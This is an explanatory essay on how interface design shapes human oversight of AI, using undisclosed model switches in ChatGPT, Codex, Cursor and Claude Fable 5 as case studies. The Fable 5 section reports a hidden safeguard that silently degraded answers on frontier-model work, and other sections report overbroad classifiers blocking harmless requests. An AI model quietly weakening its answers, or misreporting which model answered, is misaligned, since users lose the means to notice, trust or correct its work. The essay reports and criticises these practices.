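# How interface design affects whether people notice and override AI decisions

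## What has to happen before a person overrides an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and steps in when it goes wrong. Researchers worked on this problem in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories decades before chatbots, and the European Union's AI Act now requires such oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who propose oversight typically don't specify what it should consist of. Part of the answer is the interface, meaning the text, buttons and signals a person uses to follow and control the system. The interface largely determines whether a person can override the system, which means rejecting, stopping, changing or reversing its decisions.

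Many assistants now consist of several systems behind one text box. For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might ask an assistant to find the supplier invoices that the firm paid twice last quarter and to ask for the money back. That single request can go through several handoffs. A handoff is any point at which a task, or the authority to decide about it, passes between models, between an AI system and a checking system, or between an AI system and a person.

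A router first chooses a strong model to answer the request, a step called model routing. A safety check then finds bank details in the request and blocks that model, so the request goes to a smaller one. This is a fallback, a switch to another model because the first is blocked, over its usage limit or unavailable. The bookkeeper sees the assistant's usual name before and after the switch. The smaller model writes a plan and passes it to an agent, a program that can use tools. The agent opens the ledger, compares 400 invoices and drafts emails. The screen now shows a spinner and a collapsed trace, the record of plans, steps and sources that an agent shows its user.

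The agent lists eleven payments as duplicates. For the ten smallest, a checking model approves the emails and the agent sends them, which adds one line to the trace. The eleventh, for €4,200, goes to the bookkeeper. This is an escalation, which means passing a task up to a stronger model, to longer reasoning or to a person. The bookkeeper receives an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the AI system takes it. The prompt shows the supplier's name, the sum and two buttons. But the firm did not pay this invoice twice. The supplier bills in two equal instalments, as a note on the second page of the invoice explains, and the smaller model missed the note.

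Only the last of these handoffs is easy to see. A seamless interface presents several systems as one and hides the joins between them. Seamful design deliberately reveals selected joins so that people can use them. Here, a line of text might explain that a smaller model is answering because the request contains bank details. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this approach as revealing a system's limitations and gaps. The argument for hiding joins is that most never matter to the user, and every extra notice competes with the others for attention. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a reason for showing some of them, citing Enstrom and Rouse's warning that a person who doesn't know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, will have the same problems with it as members of a human team who haven't agreed who is responsible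 for what.

### The steps from a mistake to an override

Before the bookkeeper stops the mistaken email, six things have to happen.

1. The interface displays a sign of trouble, such as the words "instalment 2 of 2" from the invoice.
2. The bookkeeper sees it.
3. The bookkeeper understands it: two equal payments may both have been due.
4. The bookkeeper judges the assistant's decision to be wrong.
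5. The interface offers a way to act on that judgement, here the refuse button.
6. The bookkeeper acts before the email goes out.

The interface gave the user no button or time to stop the ten smaller emails. If one of them is also wrong, the user can only write to the supplier and apologise.

Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it, interpret it correctly, and be able to act, and a workable intervention has to exist. The list above separates understanding a sign from judging the decision wrong, because a person can understand a sign and still defer to the machine.

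Designers tend to overlook the second step, which is noticing what the interface shows. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) makes this point about computer security, where a warning can appear as intended and the user never notices it. The paper cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites did not look for the lock icon that marked the connection as secure.

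Whether a person overrides a system also depends on motive. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the system and its situation), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies these requirements to interface design. A bookkeeper whose manager counts approvals per hour may see the instalment note, understand it and click "allow" anyway.

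Some invented probabilities show how the steps combine. Suppose the interface displays a sign of trouble for 90% of mistakes, people see 80% of the signs displayed, they understand the sign and judge the decision wrong in 70% of the cases where they see it, and in 80% of those they have a way to act and use it in time. The chance that a mistake ends in an override is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40.

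Although no step looks bad, people still miss six mistakes in ten. The share of mistakes they catch also can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If a faint gray label reduces the share of people who see it from 80% to 10%, they catch only about 5% of mistakes, and perfecting every other step would raise that only to 10%. Money spent on clearer explanations or a better stop button is mostly wasted until people see the label.

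Cranor warns that people skip or repeat steps, so real cases are less orderly than the multiplication implies. For example, a bookkeeper who remembers this supplier's instalments doesn't need a sign.

### Automation bias and complacency

People can have all the evidence they need to reject an automated system's decision and still accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on such systems, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the bookkeeper reads "instalment 2 of 2", hesitates, and allows the email, assuming the assistant has checked. An omission error is missing a problem the system failed to flag, such as a twelfth invoice that the firm really did pay twice but the agent never listed.

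*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) collects real cases. In one, which did not involve AI, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because it accepted figures from a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. The paper uses accidents with driver assistance to illustrate omission. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The example is mixed because the driver had also ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

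Complacency is a related failure, in which a person monitors an automated system less closely than the situation requires. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

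That verdict conflicts with common advice. Kahn and colleagues want qualification standards for users, Mitchell and colleagues propose training in critical evaluation among other remedies, and the makers of chat assistants tell people to check the answers. Sterz and colleagues say the benefits of training are inconsistent, which is probably the safer claim, since the 2010 review predates today's assistants. Either way, a small-print warning to be careful is weak protection.

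### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" explains why the problem can grow as automation improves. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but automation makes people worse at both tasks.

To take over a task from an automated system, a person needs skill, which fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may make the plant oscillate when they take the controls. The person also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to learn this, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, and they call the poor performance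 that follows from losing it the out-of-the-loop problem. Situation awareness includes mode awareness, which is knowing what state an automated system is in and what it will do next. A bookkeeper who mistakes the fallback model for the usual one has lost mode awareness without doing anything wrong.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Plant owners also ask the operator to check the work of a computer they installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

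The half-hour limit applies to watching screens on which almost nothing happens. It does not transfer directly to supervising AI agents, which produce dense records faster than people can review them. The rest of the argument transfers better. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents and conclude that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight, partly through approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their case that users of agents suffer a lasting loss of skill still relies heavily on self-reports and early studies.

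An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully. Silently falling back to a weaker model is a form of graceful degradation, because the answers keep arriving in the same format and under the same name but contain more mistakes.

### When checking less is reasonable

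Someone who checks very little is not necessarily complacent. Checking takes time, and when a system is nearly always right most of that time buys nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this into a small mathematical model. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. Finding an error that is there takes κ minutes of looking on average, and the chance of still having missed it shrinks exponentially as the search goes on. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes if the worker finds it, and an error that slips through costs *c* minutes later. Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as the chance that the draft holds an error the worker has not yet found is above

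q† = κ / (c − R).

A worker who wants to minimise total time therefore checks for κ ln(*q*/q†) minutes, and does not check at all if *q* starts out below q†. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, which puts q† at about 0.85%. With those costs the formulas give the following:

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors that slip through, per 1,000 drafts |
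|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the worker saves time and the same number of errors get through. The share of errors the worker catches falls from 92% to 15%, so an auditor who saw only that share might conclude that the worker had become complacent, even though the worker behaved sensibly throughout.

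All this assumes that the worker knows the error rate, which a hidden handoff can change. Suppose the bookkeeper has learned that the assistant gets 1% of drafts wrong and spends 50 seconds checking each one. The system then silently switches to a model that gets 10% wrong. The bookkeeper still spends 50 seconds on each draft and now misses about 85 errors per 1,000 drafts, up from 8.5. Compared with someone who knew the true rate, the bookkeeper appears to save about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted. Overestimating the error rate tenfold does less harm, wasting about 7 minutes.

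The only experiment in Lijo's paper tested this model of checking on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The direction of the effect fits the model, but its size can't be used to predict what a bookkeeper would do.

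### Catching errors without rejecting everything

Describing how well people oversee an AI system requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that they catch. The false alarm rate is the share of correct AI decisions that they wrongly reject. Both come from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how readily the observer reports one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer of an AI system as such an observer. Testers can measure the detection rate by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among normal outputs.

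In another invented case, an assistant makes 1,000 refund decisions and gets 50 wrong. With the old screen, staff reject 30 of the wrong decisions and 38 of the 950 correct ones, a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 4%. A new screen puts a red warning on every decision, and staff now reject 45 of the wrong decisions and 760 of the correct ones. The detection rate has risen to 90%, but the false alarm rate has risen to 80%, and staff have become worse at telling correct decisions from wrong ones. If they rejected all 1,000, the detection rate would be 100%, but the firm would have to make every decision by hand.

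The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Needless rejections can cause harm. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's AEGIS weapons system in which the harm came from bias against the automation. Needless rejections also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

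## Finding where an assistant switches models or passes work on

Designers need a list of handoffs before they can decide which ones to show. The model menu is a poor source for this list because it shows the model the user chose, which may not be the one that answered. In 2025 and 2026, users of several products discovered through log files, bills and forum posts that models had been switched with no indication on screen.

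Sorting the list by cause is useful because the cause determines when a handoff happens and what the user loses. Five causes cover most of the switches in current assistants.

| Cause | What triggers the handoff | What can change for the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | A router rates the request as easy or hard | Speed and depth of reasoning | ChatGPT's Auto mode |
| Cost or usage limit | The user runs out of an allowance | A smaller model or less reasoning until the allowance resets | ChatGPT after the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit |
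| Safety | A classifier flags the request, or something the model has read | A stricter or less capable model, or a refusal | Claude Fable 5 |
| Outage | A model fails, or its maker withdraws it | A different model, or the same model on other servers | Cursor in June 2026 |
| Delegation | An agent gives part of the job to another agent | Part of the work comes from a model the user did not choose | Codex |

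The classifier in the safety row is a separate AI system that looks for signs of misuse. For each handoff, an auditor writes down the trigger, the change and what every screen shows at that moment. The auditor then compares the screen with a record from outside the interface, such as the model name in a log or the usage statement. If the two differ, the auditor has found an undisclosed handoff. (Whether the record itself is accurate is a matter for a separate test.)

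### Usage limits, outages and delegation

In June 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, selected Claude Opus 4.8 but kept getting Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model. ralfzosel (2026) reported this as a bug in *Selecting Opus 4.8 switches back to Composer 2.5*, then found that a usage limit had caused the switch. Cursor's Editor Mode displayed "Switched to composer-2.5 after reaching API limit", but its Agent Mode displayed nothing. A product can therefore disclose a switch in one mode but not in another, and an auditor who tests only the first will miss the undisclosed switches.

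A more confusing case arose in the same month, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended access to Claude Fable 5 shortly after releasing it. *No Fable 5 in Model List* (2026), a Cursor support thread, places the withdrawal in June and the model's return by early July. In the meantime, Paul_Harker, in *[Bug] I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, reported that Composer was answering although the menu was set to Fable. Cursor's reply confirmed that the menu still showed Fable with no message that it was unavailable, and agreed that this looked confusing. The reply also had to rule out a file name as the cause, apparently because the name contained the word "Fable". Both of these users noticed something was wrong but mistook a deliberate switch for a software fault.

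Some outage notices appear only outside the product. When requests to GPT-5.3 Codex began failing on July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) posted on its status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic. It did not specify whether the requests went to a different model or to the same model on other servers. Only a different model would matter much to someone checking the output, so an inventory has to record where requests were rerouted as well as that they were rerouted.

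Delegation is the hardest cause to trace from the outside because the chosen model still does some of the work. In the discussion *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had selected GPT-5.5 at high effort but found the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in the usage record. Another participant believed that Codex's memory features also used other models in the background, but nobody in the discussion could confirm how OpenAI divided the work. In the release notes for version 0.85.0 of the Codex command-line tool, OpenAI describes sending each exchange between agents as an event that programs running Codex can display. The information can therefore be available without appearing on screen, depending on how the program's developers built it.

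A sixth kind of change happens when the company moves a menu label to a new model. It is easy to leave off the list because no single request triggers it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people who had selected "Latest" in the ChatGPT menu moved to GPT-6, and later to GPT-6.2, at the same thinking level, while people who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. Someone who learned last month which mistakes "Latest" tends to make may now be checking a different model's work.

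### ChatGPT from the GPT-5 router to thinking levels

OpenAI has tried most of the available ways to handle routing by difficulty in ChatGPT. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose which of several models would answer each request. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model. OpenAI's documentation listed fast variants such as gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini, and slower reasoning variants such as gpt-5-thinking.

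The router had decent arguments in its favor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the old model menu a "very confusing mess", and people who cannot tell the model names apart will not choose well between them. Routing also saves money, because easy questions can go to cheap models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the idea was intuitive but "making it really work is very nontrivial", and also suspected, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other.

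Within days, users complained about lost control, weaker answers and the disappearance of GPT-4o, an older model that some had treated as a friend or therapist. Some suspected OpenAI of using the router to save money. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

These complaints show that people were dissatisfied, but not that the router made anyone worse at monitoring ChatGPT, because nobody in these accounts measured how many wrong answers users caught with and without it. The complaints are also mixed evidence about routing, since some people who complained about the launch missed GPT-4o's personality, while others got shallow answers to hard questions.

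OpenAI then gave users back some of the choice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes three settings, of which Auto kept the router. Altman expected most people to want Auto. Users could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written an answer, but this informed only people who already wondered and knew where to point the mouse. Choosing Thinking didn't rule out a handoff either, because after 3,000 messages in a week, ChatGPT automatically moved the user to the smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini.

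In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second router, for safety, which moved individual messages to a stricter model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said they could find out by asking it. But people rarely ask about a switch they don't suspect. OpenAI had presented this kind of routing as protection for people in acute distress, but one user's technical review found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered it.

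Paying subscribers objected that they had picked one model and were getting another. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Because the router worked message by message, a single conversation could contain answers from two models in any order, so each answer would have needed its own label instead of one at the top of the window.

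By the time GPT-5.4 was the newest version, in 2026, OpenAI had reorganised the menu so that users chose how long the model should reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* lists up to three choices, depending on the subscription: Instant, Thinking and Pro. Automatic switching from Instant to Thinking, which had been central to the product, became an option users could turn on under "Configure".

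The late-2026 version splits effort more finely, into Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, with the available levels depending on the plan. When GPT-6 is selected, these labels still cover more than one model, with GPT-6 Sol handling the first four levels and GPT-6 Astra handling Pro. On free accounts and the cheap Go plan, a "Think" button gives harder questions more reasoning but keeps them on the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Companies on the Business plan have a setting that controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking on its own while Instant is selected, so some routing by difficulty remains there.

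Usage limits still cause automatic switches. OpenAI warns that a person who reaches a Thinking limit may continue on "another available model", but does not say which one. On the $200 Pro plan, someone who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which is both an older model and a lower effort setting. OpenAI promises to show when an allowance resets, if it has that information. It does not say whether a notice names the replacement model, so an auditor would have to use up the allowance on a test account to find out.

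### Codex and the switch that users found in their logs

OpenAI had a stronger reason to switch models in Codex. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 5, 2026) describes the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, which requires extra safeguards under its own rules. One safeguard used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send those requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that legitimate security work, and sometimes unrelated work, could set off the classifiers. People could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

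Users were rerouted to a different model before the notices were introduced. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a subscriber reports working with GPT-5.3-Codex from the morning of February 12, then noticing that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber then switched on Codex's logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. The subscriber later wrote that the problem had returned despite identity verification, and that the difference was by then easy to spot.

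Users may still need labels, even though one alert subscriber noticed the switch. People who don't notice a switch don't post about it, so one post doesn't show how many others kept working with GPT-5.2 while thinking it was GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber's clue was also mostly speed, and a replacement model that is just as fast would not provide it.

OpenAI first added rerouting notices to a test version of the command-line tool and promised them for all other versions within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant quotes the plan to tell users about the rerouting and give them a link to the verification process, and accuses OpenAI of locking people out over false alarms. *Feat*, a change to the Codex source code, added a "model/rerouted" event that any program built on Codex can pick up and display. Its developers made the event general so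 that it could later cover other causes of rerouting, such as a shortage of capacity.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two places where a reroute was visible as of April 30: a notice in the command-line tool or app, and the model name in the logs. A single flagged request goes to GPT-5.2, but repeated flags can send all of an account's requests there until the user resolves the flags or the restriction lifts. Missing an account-wide reroute does much more damage to someone's work, so an inventory should list it separately. Vaughan counts dozens of false alarms reported by developers, but that count is little help in judging the classifier's accuracy without the number of correctly flagged requests.

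### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a disclosed fallback for some requests and an undisclosed weakening of answers to others. Anthropic said at launch that its classifiers would send requests in three areas to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). It promised to inform users whenever this happened. It expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and conceded that they would catch some harmless requests.

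Averages like that can mislead people whose work lies close to a restricted area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and safety disclosures, reports results for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks. In 20.9% of the trials, Fable hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable scored 84.3%. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Everyday work differs from a benchmark, but a programmer with similar tasks would encounter the fallback routinely, so the inventory should record how often it happens in that person's kind of work.

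The undisclosed safeguard covered a fourth area, the development of frontier (most advanced) language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the system card passage describing it, but Willison (2026) preserved the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The original passage listed examples of affected requests, including building the pipelines and distributed computing systems that train large models, and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model. Instead, the company would make Fable less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small set of additional trained weights.

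Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes the company as expecting Claude to remain helpful, with little change in its behaviour beyond being less useful for building frontier models.

Some press accounts were imprecise about the mechanism. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original wording rules out. In the revised system card, Anthropic confirms that the first version modified Claude's capabilities while it ran, and says that unlaunched early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

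The Codex subscriber could catch the switch because the log named a different model. With Fable's hidden safeguard, a log would have correctly named Fable 5, because strictly speaking the task never passed to another model. An auditor who listed only model names would therefore have missed the safeguard. Finding it from outside would have required repeatedly testing answer quality on the affected topics or reading page 13 of a 319-page document.

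Several people did read it, and the reaction began within hours. On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests about frontier model development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. Software that called the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on June 11. It kept the restriction on frontier model development and defended it partly on national security grounds, arguing that Claude should not help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

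### The argument over hiding a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target requests more narrowly, which the company said let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives.

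This reasoning is sound but limited. Every visible block gives a determined opponent some information about where the boundary lies. A company that expects this will draw the boundary wider, and more harmless requests will fall inside it. Hiding the safeguard makes the boundary harder to find, so the company can draw it close to the requests it wants to stop. Under this argument, disclosure harms ordinary users with innocent questions.

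In Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Fable's visible safeguards were already flagging many harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" on June 10 triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic had deliberately tuned the filters to be cautious so that it could launch sooner, so this example doesn't prove that visibility made them broad. It does show one advantage of visibility, since the person affected by a mistake can recognise and report it.

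People whom the hidden safeguard caught by mistake would have had no such chance. Suppose a university researcher asked Fable for help with a training system for a small public-interest model, and the classifier mistook this for frontier development. A visible fallback would lower the quality of the help, but the researcher would know this. If the fallback were hidden, the researcher would get a plausible but weaker design, build it, and might conclude that the idea was bad. People can't report false positives they can't see, so the claim of "very few" had to rest on Anthropic's own estimates.

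Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Other critics feared that researchers could no longer benchmark Fable, because a poor score might reflect the model's real ability or an intervention. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned".

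The loss of trust also extends beyond the 0.03% of traffic that was affected, because a user who got a disappointing answer about machine learning couldn't tell whether that request was among those affected or how closely to check the answer.

Some of the anger was about more than concealment. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding back everyone else, and an on-screen notice doesn't address that. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. As with ChatGPT, the outcry is evidence of dissatisfaction, but the critics were mostly reacting to an announced policy. Their posts do not show how often anyone received a weakened answer or how many recipients would have failed to notice.

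The critics still have the stronger argument on human oversight, because a person can't override a decision without some sign that it happened, and this safeguard was designed to give none. Anthropic's point about probing is still a reason to expect more false alarms from visible safeguards. Comparing false alarm rates before and after the June change would do much to show how many more. A company can also tell users that a switch happened, and roughly why, without publishing the exact rule that triggered it.

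### What Claude shows today, and what Cursor showed

Anthropic now does roughly that. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the arrangement covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the replacement model depends on the topic. Opus 5 takes flagged requests about biology, chemistry and frontier model development, and Opus 4.8 takes those about offensive hacking techniques. Claude blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback.

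When a fallback happens in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice explaining that the model switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation, so it correctly shows which model will answer next, unlike Cursor's menu during the June outage. But one flagged message lowers the quality of every later answer until the user switches back by hand. Even then, Fable may fall back again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

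Something the user never typed may trigger the switch, because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services. A bookkeeper who attaches a chemical supplier's invoice might see the model change without having asked anything about chemistry. If the notice mentioned only the switch, the bookkeeper would have to guess the cause, much like the Cursor user with the file name.

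Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. This interrupts the user but lets them decide whether to use the fallback. Switching is on by default, so people who have never opened the settings page will get the fallback automatically.

By contrast, when software developers use Claude through its API, the interface for calling a model from another program, nothing falls back unless the developer sets it up. A blocked request returns 200, the web's standard code for success, with a "stop reason", so a program that checks only for error codes could treat the refusal as a normal response. If the developer turns on automatic fallback, the response records the switch, according to the Anthropic system card, and the developer decides whether to show it to the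 end user.

Cursor did not show users when a request switched from Fable 5 to Opus. When Cursor's *Claude Fable 5* announced the model's arrival, one user quoted the company's statement that flagged requests would go to Opus automatically so that work could continue without an error. The user would rather have stopped the chat than move to Opus unknowingly. In a separate thread, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a staff member confirmed that the editor had no indicator. The request still appeared as Fable 5, even if the switch came in the middle of a reply, and Opus 4.8 appeared only in the usage or billing breakdown.

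The staff member said the switch was Anthropic's decision and happened inside Anthropic. That doesn't quite match Anthropic's account, in which API customers have to opt in to automatic fallback and then receive a record of it. If that applied to Cursor, the editor probably had the information needed to correct the name on the screen. The staff member logged a request for an indicator and noted that other users had already asked for one. Until it was added, a programmer who wanted to know which model had written a piece of code had to look for Opus charges on the bill.

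## Choosing which handoffs the user should see

Cursor could have saved programmers from searching their bills for Opus charges by displaying one line of text. But an assistant that announced every handoff would be tiresome, since even the bookkeeper's single request went through several. Designers have to leave out most handoffs, and they need a reason for showing the ones they keep.

### Beautiful seams

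The idea of seamful design comes from ubiquitous computing, a field that puts many small computers throughout people's surroundings. In the talk *Building Invisible Interfaces* (1994), Mark Weiser of the Xerox research centre PARC called "seamless" a misleading concept and said the goal should be "seamful systems, with beautiful seams". Weiser argued that it is easy to make everything the same but hard to let each thing be itself alongside other things.

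In the same talk, Weiser praised tools that stay out of the way, like a good pencil, because he did not want people to think about machinery all day. One example was a string that hung from an office ceiling. A motor turned it slightly for every packet of data on the network, so when the network was busy the string spun fast, and people could hear it without looking up from their work.

Weiser also asked how much to hide when a wireless connection's speed keeps changing, and listed three options: feedback inside the application, a separate control panel, or letting people infer the speed from performance. Assistants in 2026 still use all three. Claude's apps label the answer, Cursor kept the information on a usage page, and the Codex subscriber had to guess from a slower reply.

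In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, Chalmers and MacColl developed the idea using a mobile phone as an example. The phone shows signal strength because a caller with a weak signal can walk to the window. It hides the moment when one network cell passes the call to the next, because most callers don't want or need to know. Some phones could display the current cell, and one of the two authors had turned this on. Chalmers and MacColl did not claim that seamlessness is always bad or seamfulness always good.

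Chalmers and MacColl also described a case where they had hidden too much. Their museum system let a visitor with a handheld computer tour an exhibition with two remote visitors, who followed the handheld's position on a map or in a 3D model. The sensors were off by more than half a metre about half the time, but the display showed an exact position, which sometimes jumped by up to two metres. Participants sometimes struggled to tell what the others were looking at, although they cleared up some of the confusion by talking. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that showing an area instead of a point might have worked better, and had begun to develop such displays.

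Showing an assistant's usual name during a fallback is a similar mistake. If an app can't determine which of two models wrote an answer, it could name both.

Inman and Ribes, later writers on seamful design, rejected the idea that seamful and seamless design are rivals. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises Inman and Ribes's point that no system reveals everything, so designers must decide which boundaries to reveal and which to hide. Hiding a switch between models is as much a design decision as labelling it.

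### Reasons to hide a handoff

Most handoffs should probably stay hidden. A bookkeeper who wants to find duplicate payments shouldn't have to learn how the assistant works first. Notices also compete for the user's attention, and a notice that ends in a question makes the user choose, often between models they can't tell apart.

However, *Sensible AI* (2022) argues that effortless tools can lead people to think automatically and use a model's output without enough deliberation. It suggests that a system showing a doctor a predicted diagnosis could also prompt the doctor to look at similar cases with different diagnoses. This is an argument from psychology. Such a prompt also takes the doctor's time, even when the prediction is right.

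Mobile phone calls are the best example of when to hide a handoff, because the call continues unchanged when a new cell takes over. If one AI model could take over from another as smoothly, users would have little reason to care which one was running.

### What a switch does to unfinished work

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose solutions can be tested automatically. One model started each task and another took over partway through. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

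The researchers set seven switch points, from very early in a run to the point by which half of the starting model's runs would have ended. In the standard version, the new model received the edited files and the full record of its predecessor's work. The experiment took 58,000 runs, including variants and single-model runs.

| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | With the switch | Share of the gap recovered |
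|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 47% |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 36% |
| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 50% |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 79% |

The first three columns of figures give the percentage of tasks solved. The last column gives the gain over the weaker model divided by the difference between the two models, averaged over the switch points. The single-model figures vary between rows because each row includes only tasks that were unfinished at the time of the switch.

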